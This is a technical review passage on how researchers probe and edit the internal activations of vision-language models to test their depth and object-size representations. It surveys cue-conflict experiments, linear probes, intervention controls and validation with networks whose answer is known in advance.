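Zou and Marttinen rendered scenes of two simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor, 2.5 to 7 m from the camera. They chose each object's depth, visual angle and position in the picture independently, and these determined its physical size. In the size-conflict scenes, the closer object looks smaller and both objects are at the same height in the picture. In the vertical-conflict scenes, the closer object is higher in the picture and both look equally large. There are 500 scenes of each kind, and another 500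 in which apparent size and height in the picture both correctly indicate which object is closer.

Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94% of the scenes with correct cues, 50% of the size-conflict scenes and 43% of the vertical-conflict scenes. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the figures were 99%, 42% and 7%. Vertical position misled eight of the eleven models more than image extent did. The effects were smaller in photographs with sensor depth, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 89% with correct cues to 78% with size conflicts and 75% with vertical conflicts.

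Dan found no such influence of pixel area on frontier models, but in those scenes the models could have used vertical position to find the answer, which isn't possible in Zou and Marttinen's size-conflict scenes.

To find out whether the models nevertheless encoded the correct order, Zou and Marttinen examined the image tokens, which are the vectors that represent small areas of the picture inside the language model. They averaged the tokens covering each object to get vectors c_A and c_B, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the difference which object was closer. The classifier supplies a direction v, and the depth readout is

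z = v · (c_A − c_B)

A positive z favours A as the closer object. The classifier was trained on a separate set of scenes in which neither image extent nor vertical position predicted depth order, so it could not succeed by using either cue alone.

On the vertical-conflict scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's readout was correct 99% of the time and its answers 43%. The readout must therefore have been correct in at least 98% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues call this kind of error a cognitive failure in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). In a perceptual failure, by contrast, a linear probe can't find the information either.

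Information about the correct order is present at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A probe there could predict the letter of the correct option in up to 91% of rendered scenes, but a probe for which object was closer, regardless of its letter, did little better than chance.

A good readout could come from something other than the current picture, such as a tendency for cups to be nearer than sofas. Zou and Marttinen checked this in several ways:

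| Qwen3-VL-8B, vertical conflict | Rendered scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 99% | 83% |
| Grey picture, same object positions | 63% | 40% |
| A different picture, same object positions | 49% | 40% |

The readout depends on the picture. Object categories don't explain its accuracy, which on photographs was 84.4% for pairs of categories that the classifier had never seen together and 84.5% overall. The 40% scores suggest that position still has some influence. A readout that treated objects lower in the picture as closer would be wrong in every vertical-conflict picture, so even a slight tendency to do so would push accuracy below 50%.

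It is less certain whether v represents distance. The rendered rooms contain fog that thickens with depth and a light at the camera, so farther objects look hazier and dimmer. A direction for haze would predict depth order in these rooms about as well as a direction for distance. Zou and Marttinen fitted a new direction for the photographs, so success there doesn't show that the rendered-scene direction represented distance. The difference matters for a size experiment because making the model represent an object as hazier might not increase its estimate of the object's size.

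### Writing the depth readout back

Zou and Marttinen next tested whether a stronger depth signal would change the answers. They edited each image token x of the two objects at one layer:

- for object A, x′ = x + α m sign(z) v
- for object B, x′ = x − α m sign(z) v

Here m is the average length of a token vector at that layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit pushes the two objects apart along v, keeping the order given by the model's readout. It uses no true depths at test time, so if the readout has the order wrong, the edit strengthens the error. The layer and strength were chosen on separate data.

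The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the rendered scenes before and after the edit:

| Model | Size conflict | Vertical conflict | Cues correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 → 91 | 43 → 71 | 94 → 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35 → 85 | 45 → 84 | 97 → 100 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42 → 84 | 7 → 47 | 99 → 97 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39 → 45 | 24 → 32 | 98 → 98 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43 → 52 | 34 → 38 | 98 → 97 |

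Editing Qwen3-VL-8B along random directions had almost no effect (52% and 42% in the conflict scenes), and reversing the original edit reversed its effect on the answers. Applying the original direction to the last prompt token did little (51% and 48%), as did telling the model not to rely on the two cues (46% and 36%) or giving it a predicted depth map (49% and 52%). There is good evidence that later layers respond to this signal, because the edit works only along the right direction and on the right tokens.

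The gains were much smaller in photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 78% to 79% under size conflict and from 75% to 81% under vertical conflict, but fell by one percentage point when the cues were correct. Gemma-4-12B got worse in all three conditions. On CV-Bench's depth questions, the edit lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 96% to 94%.

The corrections show that activity along v can change the answer, but not that it normally has much effect. For Qwen3-VL-8B's rendered scenes, α was 1, so the edit moved each object's tokens by as much as the length of an average token. Before the edit, the model's preference between the two answers varied only weakly with z in those scenes. In photographs, the preference followed z more closely, so the unedited model may rely on the signal there. A drop in accuracy when the signal is weakened would be better evidence that the model normally uses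 it.

Dan tried an edit more like the distance swap in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For statements that one object is closer than another, Dan exchanged the two objects' values along a direction for depth. At layers 8 and 12, the exchange shifted the models toward answering "true" when the swapped depths made the statement true, and away from it when they made the statement false. Few answers changed, however. At layer 12, an exchange of four times the natural size reversed 7 to 9% of them, compared with 2 to 3% for random edits, and by layer 20 the exchange had no effect. Depth was so closely tied to an object's row in the picture that Dan could not tell which of the two the edit had changed.

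Edits can also target the words of the question instead of the image tokens. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that vision-language models attach an object's position to the word that names it in the question. They placed rendered objects on a 4 × 4 grid and averaged the word's activity over many objects to get a vector for each position. In questions about real photographs, adding these vectors to the object's word reversed nearly two thirds of answers about left and right in the median of eleven models. Noise vectors of the same length reversed 30%, so even an edit that changes many answers needs a noise control to show that the vector's direction matters.

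### Vertical position mixed with distance

An edit to distance is hard to interpret if the same direction also encodes vertical position. For a camera height E, relative extent gives the size as E × h / v, where v is now the number of pixels from the horizon down to the object's foot. An edit that shifts the model's signals toward an object that is farther away and higher in the image would reduce its signal for v. A feature for relative extent would then rise, as a feature for distance-scaled extent should, so the swap would no longer distinguish them.

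*Why Far Looks Up* measures this mixing. For each photograph, its researchers asked a model a question about two objects, such as whether A is above or below B, then asked it again with the objects exchanged. They subtracted one set of activations at the last token from the other, which cancels much of what the two questions share. Averaging these differences over many photographs gives one vector each for above, below, far and close. Their entanglement index is

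¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The index is 0 if vertical position and distance are independent, and positive if "above" resembles "far". Opposites such as "above" and "below" point in nearly opposite directions in these models, so the index is close to the cosine between "above" and "far". It was 0.28 for Molmo-7B, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.54 for NVILA-Lite-2B. A value of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, when independent directions would be at 90.

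Part of this overlap may come from the photographs, which are from EmbSpatial-Bench. The farther object is higher in 81% of that benchmark's depth questions, so a model that encoded both relations correctly and separately could still have some "above" in its average vector for "far". The measurement also comes from the last token of the question, so it doesn't show that the image tokens mix the two relations in the same way.

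The models' answers do show that vertical position affects depth judgements. The researchers rendered a square tunnel with one object farther away than the other, and moved each object through 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling. This changed where the objects appeared in the picture but not which one was closer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score, based on the probability it gave to the correct answer, was 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88, respectively.

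In another version of the tunnel, the researchers kept the depths fixed and changed the objects' sizes. The two sizes always added up to 0.4, so as the farther object grew from 0.1 to 0.3, the nearer one shrank from 0.3 to 0.1. They tested models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on up to two million spatial questions:

| Model | Farther object small | Farther object large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
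| Molmo-7B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million questions | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million questions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.51 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million questions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

*Why Far Looks Up* describes the larger gaps in Molmo and NVILA after fine-tuning as a stronger reliance on apparent size. This is only partly right, because both models also improved when size was misleading. Before fine-tuning they were close to chance, and a model that guesses has no gap. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's small gaps likewise reflect near-chance accuracy rather than robustness. RoboRefer-2B, which starts from the same base as NVILA and trains on more than 20 million samples, has good accuracy and a small gap.

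Fine-tuning had equally mixed effects on vertical position. In EmbSpatial-Bench's photographs, NVILA's accuracy when the farther object was lower fell from 27% to 16% after 80,000 questions, then rose to 41% after two million. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 33% to 24% over the full range. RoboRefer reached 60%, with an entanglement index of 0.36 compared with NVILA's 0.55 after two million questions, but their training data differ too much to attribute RoboRefer's greater accuracy to its lower entanglement. Fine-tuning also changes weights throughout a model, so it can't isolate the effect of a distance signal.

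The size variant shows that image extent affects inferred distance, which is the reverse of the influence at issue here. This effect can distort the regression on ordinary images, but not an intervention, because extent stays fixed during an intervention.

### Changing distance and reading out size

All of these experiments measure either a judgement about depth or position, or the output of a depth probe. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none that changes a model's distance signal and then reads out size. The existing methods would need only a few changes to do this.

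The images could be rendered scenes of unfamiliar shapes, with extent, distance and vertical position varying independently and no fog. To find the distance direction, the experimenter would regress the activity of each object's tokens on all three:

activity = constant + e_D ln D + e_h ln h + e_v v

The vector e_D is the change in activity per unit of log distance when extent and vertical position stay the same. Adding δ × e_D to an object's tokens should raise the log of its inferred distance by δ. Zou and Marttinen's direction can't be scaled to units of log distance, because they trained their classifier only on which object was closer.

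The model's own answers are a better readout than a linear probe for size, because an edit to distance would shift the probe's output by δ even if the network never combined extent and distance. A separately identified size feature in a later layer would also work, provided that the experimenter first removes any component of the edit along that feature. The edit could then reach the feature only through the computations in between. This is necessary because physical size also rises with distance at a constant extent, so e_D includes any size feature that the edited layer already contains.

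For each edited object, the experimenter would ask how far away it is, how tall it is, and how much of the picture's height it spans. The table gives the factors by which the answers might change after an edit meant to double the distance:

| Distance | Object size | Image extent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Distance feeds the size judgement |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Size comes from elsewhere, or the edit came too late |
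| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | The edit also shrank the extent signal |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | The edit raised every numerical answer |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The edit failed |

If the distance answer changes by some other factor, the size answer should change by the same factor. Plotting the change in log size against the change in log distance for several values of δ would give a slope of 1 for full distance scaling and 0 for no scaling.

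Questions that compare two objects, A and B, would provide another check. An edit that makes A seem farther away should make the model more likely to answer A when asked which object is taller, and B when asked which is closer. An edit that only made the model more likely to name A would not produce the second result. The experimenter should also repeat the test with e_v, the direction for vertical position. If that edit changes the size answers and the distance edit doesn't, relative extent is the better explanation.

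Qwen3-VL-8B is an obvious candidate because write-back changes its depth answers, but its "taller" gap in CueClash suggests that it may not correct size for distance. A model that bases its height answers on silhouettes would give the result in the table's second row however accurate its distance signal was. The experimenter should therefore first choose a model whose size answers on unedited images have a constancy index well above 0.

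## Checking that the tests themselves are valid

The most direct way to check a size test is to run it on networks for which the right answer is already known. If the test detects object size in a network that learned only to measure outlines, the test is faulty.

### Networks with a known answer

In one proposed design, an experimenter renders ten invented shapes on a floor with one fixed camera, varying shape, image extent and distance independently. Three copies of a network then learn different tasks from the same pictures. The first learns to output image extent. The second learns to output object size, so it has to correct the extent for distance. The third learns to output a "usual size" that the experimenter assigned arbitrarily to each shape, so it has to recognise the shape and ignore extent and distance.

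The table gives the factor by which each network's output should change:

| Manipulation | Extent network | Object-size network | Category network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved twice as far away, same physical size | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Object moved twice as far away, same extent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2× digital zoom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Object's image shrunk to half, foot in place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Internal distance signal doubled | 1 | 2 | 1 |

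The zoom leaves the object-size network's output unchanged because the network assumes its training camera and so halves the distance.

Each row separates one network from the other two but doesn't distinguish between those two. A test that used only the first and third rows could not distinguish object size from category size, however many pictures it included. Any two rows that separate out different networks are enough to identify all three.

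The experimenter should train a fourth network on relative extent by having it report the object's width in floor tiles while the tiles vary in size. If this network also has a constancy index of 1 on a test, then an index of 1 on that test is not evidence of distance scaling in other networks. The experimenter should also train each kind of network from many random starting points, because even if a test labels all 20 networks of one kind correctly, its true error rate for that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

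Training determines what a network outputs, but not how it computes that output. The object-size network could use the horizon ratio, for example, and the extent network could retain distance information that its task doesn't require. To check a test of internal features, the experimenter therefore has to control the mechanism as well as the output.

Language researchers have built networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) uses programs of this kind to train 85 transformers that are more natural than Tracr's, and adds one for a simplified language task. During training, internal values from one input are replaced with those from another. The output has to change as the program's would if the replaced value corresponds to a step in the program, and stay the same otherwise. All the networks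 met both requirements on 100% of validation inputs.

A test of size representations could be checked on a network built to measure log extent, estimate log distance and add the two. Swapping the activations of its distance units between two pictures should change the size output by exactly the difference in log distance. The swap should therefore give an index of 1, and any shortfall would measure the test's error. Networks built this way are probably tidier than ordinary ones, so failing on them would be strong evidence against a test, but a test that succeeds on them may still fail on a real vision model.

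### Controls for probes

A linear probe can succeed because of the input, the labels or the probe itself, and each possibility has its own control.

Training the same probes on an untrained network shows how much of their accuracy could come from the input alone. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which used probes to count shapes, retrained all of them on a randomly initialised language decoder. The same control matters for size because an untrained network still passes on much of the information in the pixels. If dark objects stand on a pale floor, the total darkness of the image nearly gives the area they cover in it, and a probe can recover that total from a layer of random weights.

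An experimenter can shuffle the labels to see how well a probe does by chance. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* for questions about where one object lies relative to another. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B were right 77 to 94% of the time with true labels and 55 to 63% with shuffled ones.

Shuffling breaks every regularity at once, so it can't reveal whether a probe has memorized a size for each shape. With ten shapes and a layer of several hundred units, a probe that can tell the shapes apart can learn any ten sizes, even random ones. A control task tests for this by giving each shape an arbitrary but consistent size. If the probe predicts those sizes as well as the true ones, it may have memorized the true ones too. Testing the probe on shapes left out of its training data guards against the same mistake.

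A third control gives a simple classifier only surface measurements. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studied vision-language models that answer questions about pictures they haven't received. Its probes could predict this behaviour from the models' internal activity, but a basic classifier using only the question's text could not, so the wording alone didn't explain the probes' success.

The visual equivalent is a reader that receives pixel measurements, as in Dan's comparison for depth. For object size this baseline is very strong. With a level camera at height E and the object's foot v pixels below the horizon, the horizon relation gives

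ln S = ln E + ln h − ln v

When the camera height is fixed, a linear readout can compute object size exactly from the logarithms of two pixel counts, h and v. A high probe score on such pictures therefore shows no more than access to h and v. To test for more than that, the experimenter has to vary the camera height or lift objects off the floor.

### A probe that fails at new distances

Suppose a layer represents only the log of image extent. An experimenter trains a probe for log object size on pictures in which sizes centre on 0.5 m and distances on 5 m. Sizes have a standard deviation of one doubling, and distances vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Because the distances vary so little, large objects nearly always have large images.

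Measured in doublings, log extent has a variance of 1² + 0.3² = 1.09 and a covariance of 1 with log size. The best linear probe therefore has a slope of 1/1.09, or 0.92. Its R² is also 0.92, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. R² is the same on new pictures from the same range.

The experimenter then moves the whole range of distances outwards without retraining the probe:

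| Test distances centred on | Correlation with object size | R² | Output for a 0.5 m object at the central distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 m |
| 10 m | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.26 m |
| 20 m | 0.96 | −2.45 | 0.14 m |

Each time an object's distance doubles, its image halves in size and the probe's estimate nearly halves too, so the probe was not measuring object size. The correlation between estimated and true size doesn't show this error because the probe underestimates every object in the test set by about the same factor. An experimenter who reported only correlations would wrongly conclude that the probe transfers perfectly.

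Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar discrepancy in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, where they could compute every relevant variable. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, then used probes to estimate each bracket's nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. On sequences longer or deeper than those in training, the correlations fell but stayed positive, while R² became negative.

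A probe that reads inferred size can also transfer poorly to new distances. If the model's inferred distances grow only as D^0.7, the probe will underestimate the size of distant objects. But with each doubling of distance, its estimate for an object of constant size will fall to 0.81 times its previous value, compared with 0.53 for the extent probe. Plotting the error against distance distinguishes the two probes better than a single score for all new distances.

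Training on a wider range of distances makes the probe harder to fool, though extent alone would still predict object size to some degree.

### Answers that don't need the picture

A probe may also read something that the model inferred from the question. Liao and colleagues replaced each picture with a plain grey one and asked the same questions. They also tried to improve the model's answers by amplifying the internal signal that seemed to encode each relation. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the percentages were:

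| Relation | Probe | Answers, real picture | Answers, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85 | 82 | 49 |
| Above or below | 94 | 59 | 60 |
| In front or behind | 77 | 31 | 45 |

Amplifying the signal raised accuracy on "above" and "below" by 21 points, but it also raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey picture. The gain is therefore weak evidence for the hidden knowledge that the middle row seems to show. The model had a strong tendency to answer "above", and the intervention changed how that tendency affected the answers without making them depend on the picture. On "front" and "behind", the model did worse than chance with the picture and recovered without it, so it was using the image but getting the wrong answer from it.

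Liao and colleagues attribute the 94% probe score to the same tendency. The grey-picture answers are not enough to establish this, because the probe could have picked up visual information that the model didn't use in its answers. Running the probe itself on grey pictures, as Zou and Marttinen did for depth, tests this directly.

Replacing the picture with a plain grey one shows whether a model can answer a size question from the words alone, for example by using the usual size of a microwave when the question names one. The model might also recognise a microwave in the picture and use its usual size, but this test can't detect that because the grey picture has no microwave to recognise. To rule that out, an experimenter still needs unfamiliar shapes or scaled copies of familiar ones.

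### Readable without being used, and used without being readable

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with interventions in a vision transformer that counts objects. Each picture contained one to ten black shapes aligned with the network's square patches, and after fine-tuning the network counted them with 100% accuracy. The study is a partial precedent for known-answer networks in vision, because Huang and Chang controlled the pictures and the task completely but didn't set the mechanism the network used to count.

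Huang and Chang used two pictures that both contained a small square, one of which also contained a rectangle. They copied the activity at the square's patch in the two-object picture into the same place in the one-object picture. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's answer changed from one object to two, even though the square was the same in both pictures. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from two to one.

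Probes had trouble reading the count from those same patches. In the final layers they read it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patches no longer affected the answer. The network produces its answer from a separate vector, the CLS token. A probe could read the count from that token by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

| Location | Probe reads the count | Copying changes the answer |
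|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Over 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Well | Yes |

Huang and Chang found the pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, using one trained network. In the middle layers, copying the rectangle's patch from a three-object picture raised the answer from one to two but never to three. A causal effect therefore doesn't prove that a patch contains an accurate value, any more than a good probe proves that the network uses one.

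The negative results may also be misleading. Editing the CLS token in the middle layers may have had no effect because later layers overwrote it with information from patches that the researchers hadn't changed. This problem is greater in vision-language models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that interventions on the last token leave 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged, because visual information is spread over many image tokens. If a distance edit at one location doesn't change a size judgement, the experimenter should edit all the object's tokens, and perhaps those of the floor around it, before concluding that the judgement doesn't depend on distance.

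Sharma and colleagues could check their interventions on the bracket networks against a mechanism they understood unusually well. The network matches each closing bracket to the most recent open one through an attention link (a connection that lets one token read from another). Blocking the correct link lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1. Removing the direction for nesting depth had no effect in the harder tasks, although a probe could read depth with a correlation of 0.67. Other interventions suggested that the readable directions help set up the attention link, so "not necessary" would be a safer description than "not used".

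### What to compare an intervention with

The usual control is an edit along a random direction, but this is often too weak a test, as it was for the depth directions in Sanghavi's vision transformer. A random edit can also do more damage than the edit being tested. When Sharma and colleagues removed the few dimensions that encoded bracket distance, accuracy barely changed, but removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it substantially. A random subspace isn't a neutral control if it overlaps with something the network depends on.

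Replacing the whole state gives a more informative comparison. For a size experiment, the source could be a second picture in which the same object is twice as far away but enlarged so that its extent in the image stays the same. The experimenter copies all the activity at the object's tokens from the second picture into the first. The effect on the size answer is the most natural measure of what those tokens contribute, because choosing what to copy involved no training.

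Experimenters often train a method to find a single direction with the desired effect, and the learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when the change is small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will select such a part.

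In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model, changing one learned direction shifted the judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire final state. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to have the largest effect.

The same inflation could make a model appear to have size constancy that it lacks. Suppose a model corrects for half of distance on a logarithmic scale. Replacing its whole state with one from an object twice as far away multiplies its size answer by 1.41, a constancy index of 0.5. An experimenter who trains a direction to produce the full correction might find one that multiplies the answer by 2, an index of 1. Replacing the rest of the state as well would multiply the answer by 0.71, bringing the total back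 to 1.41. The experimenter should therefore report the whole-state result beside the result for the learned direction.

Edits can also produce activity that never occurs when the model runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough such swaps will also produce states outside any other shape, except a box aligned with the axes.

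Distance edits face this problem whenever the objects have a usual size. Most adults in street photographs are between 1.5 and 2 m tall, so their log extent falls almost exactly as fast as their log distance rises, and the model's natural states lie in a narrow band. Doubling the distance signal while holding extent constant would correspond to a person about 3.4 m tall. The model may never have produced that state, and its answer may depend on parts of the network that photographs of people don't normally activate. Invented shapes of random size avoid this problem because the edited combination of extent and distance matches that of another ordinary object.

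Unnatural activity is harmless if later layers ignore the component that has moved outside the normal range, because the output doesn't change. But Grant and colleagues also construct examples in which such activity produces exactly the output the experimenter predicted through a hidden pathway. They recommend no single cut-off. For three common methods, they found that edited states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other. A size experiment could report both differences for each strength of edit, with the difference among natural states as a baseline. Even whole-state replacement needs this check, because it puts an object's tokens from a distant scene among floor tokens from a near one.

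### Patch counts

A larger image of an object covers more of a vision transformer's patches, so the experimenter can average over more of them. With 16-pixel patches, a 96-pixel square can cover 36 patches and a 48-pixel square 9. If the noise in each patch is independent, the average for the smaller square is twice as noisy. A probe may then make the model appear to represent nearby objects more accurately only because they fill more patches.

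Averaging activity across patches doesn't remove the effect of extent either. In the large square, 20 of the 36 patches lie along the edge, compared with 8 of 9 in the small square. If edge patches respond to the background, the average changes with extent even when every interior patch has the same activity.

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) measured how much a model's activity for an object changed when they removed the object's surroundings. The models answered more accurately when this activity was more stable, but larger objects might simply have yielded better estimates of stability. When they added the object's area to the regression, stability still predicted accuracy in both models and all three tasks. For size features, choosing the same number of interior patches from every object would be a stronger control,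 because a regression removes only the form of dependence on area that its equation includes.

An apparent effect of image extent can also come from another variable that correlates with it. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used probes to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The distance between patches explained most of this drop, because pairs in large objects are farther apart on average. For patches three to six units apart in DINOv3, a self-supervised image encoder, the probability of a "same object" response was between 0.66 and 0.67 for every size group. Singal also found that matching objects for size removed an apparent advantage of 8 to 10 points for partly hidden objects over fully visible ones.

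### Vertical position and the position code

An object's vertical position in the picture is the most persistent confound for distance. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was closer in 76% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position. The object with the larger image was closer in only 58% of pairs with a clear difference in image extent.

Like EmbSpatial-Bench, CV-Bench rewards the use of height. *Why Far Looks Up* reports that a rule that the higher object is always farther would get 85% of CV-Bench's depth questions right, excluding those about objects at similar heights. The size of the resulting bias depends on the pictures as well as the model. After training on two million spatial questions, NVILA-Lite-2B was 20 points less accurate on EmbSpatial-Bench when the rule failed than when it held, but only 3 points less accurate on CV-Bench.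 An experimenter who had used only CV-Bench might have stopped controlling for height.

A network also has information about position that isn't in the pixels. A vision transformer would otherwise treat a patch much the same wherever it appeared, so designers attach a position code that indicates its row and column. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) looked for this code in the final layer of several networks, using microscope images of uniform materials with no natural top or bottom. In DINOv2, an earlier encoder from the same family as DINOv3, linear probes could predict position along various axes with an R² of about 0.8 or more. The activity of some units rose from one side of the image to the other, whatever the image showed. CLIP and networks trained with labels had much less positional information.

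On a rendered floor, a distance probe could get a good score from those position-coding units alone. Running the trained probe on a uniform texture would test for this. If its output still changes steadily from bottom to top, it has learned the position code. Pawlowsky and colleagues also retrained DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a code based on distances between patches, which left much less positional information in the models' activity. Comparing distance probes on the original and retrained models would be another control.

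In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the column numbers in the image encoder's position code without moving any pixels. Three models then answered 84 to 93% of left-right questions as they would for a mirrored picture. The encoder's position code evidently has a strong effect on what these models report.

They then reversed the row numbers and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B which object was closer. This changed 44% of its answers, compared with 20% for reversing the columns. Of the changed answers, 95% named the higher object as closer, as expected if the model had been using height as a cue and the edit reversed it.

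Other rearrangements of the rows, most of them random, undermine this interpretation. They changed fewer answers, but 94% of the changes were from the lower object to the higher one. The lower object was originally the answer 87% of the time, and with only two options, any change to those answers had to be to the higher object. We should therefore expect a high share if scrambling the rows mainly changes answers that relied on height. Damage to the position code doesn't always have this effect. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the columns in similar ways, only 50% of the changes were to the higher object. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model's use of height depends on an intact row code, though Cui and colleagues didn't find this dependence when they tested the model on EmbSpatial-Bench.

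A size experiment could use this edit while holding pixel extent exactly constant, as long as it included the random rearrangements. Numerical size answers would be more informative than a choice between two objects, because a two-way choice can only change by reversing.

### Tests that agree because they share a confound

Liao and colleagues write that the agreement between their probe and their intervention "is not corroboration", because neither test measured whether the answers depended on the picture. We can calculate how much a second test adds.

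Suppose an experimenter gives a feature a 25% chance of tracking object size. A test comes out positive for 90% of features that track it and 20% of features that don't. One positive result raises the probability to 60%. If a second test has the same error rates and makes errors independently of the first, two positive results raise it to 87%. If both tests give wrong results for exactly the same features, the second positive result leaves the probability at 60%.

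Several size tests could easily be wrong for the same reason. In floor scenes, objects that are farther away also appear higher in the picture, so a regression can attribute an effect of height to distance. A probe trained on those scenes can learn height in place of distance, and an edit along the probe's direction then has the same flaw. The upright Ponzo figure also has this problem, since the target that looks farther away is the higher one. A feature that added image extent to vertical position could pass all four tests without any information about distance.

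Repeating the regression with objects that hang from a ceiling would be more useful than running a fifth test with objects on the floor. Hanging objects appear lower in the image as they move away. At constant extent, the response of a feature that tracks height in the image would therefore fall with distance, giving a negative b2, while b2 would stay positive for a feature that scales extent by distance.
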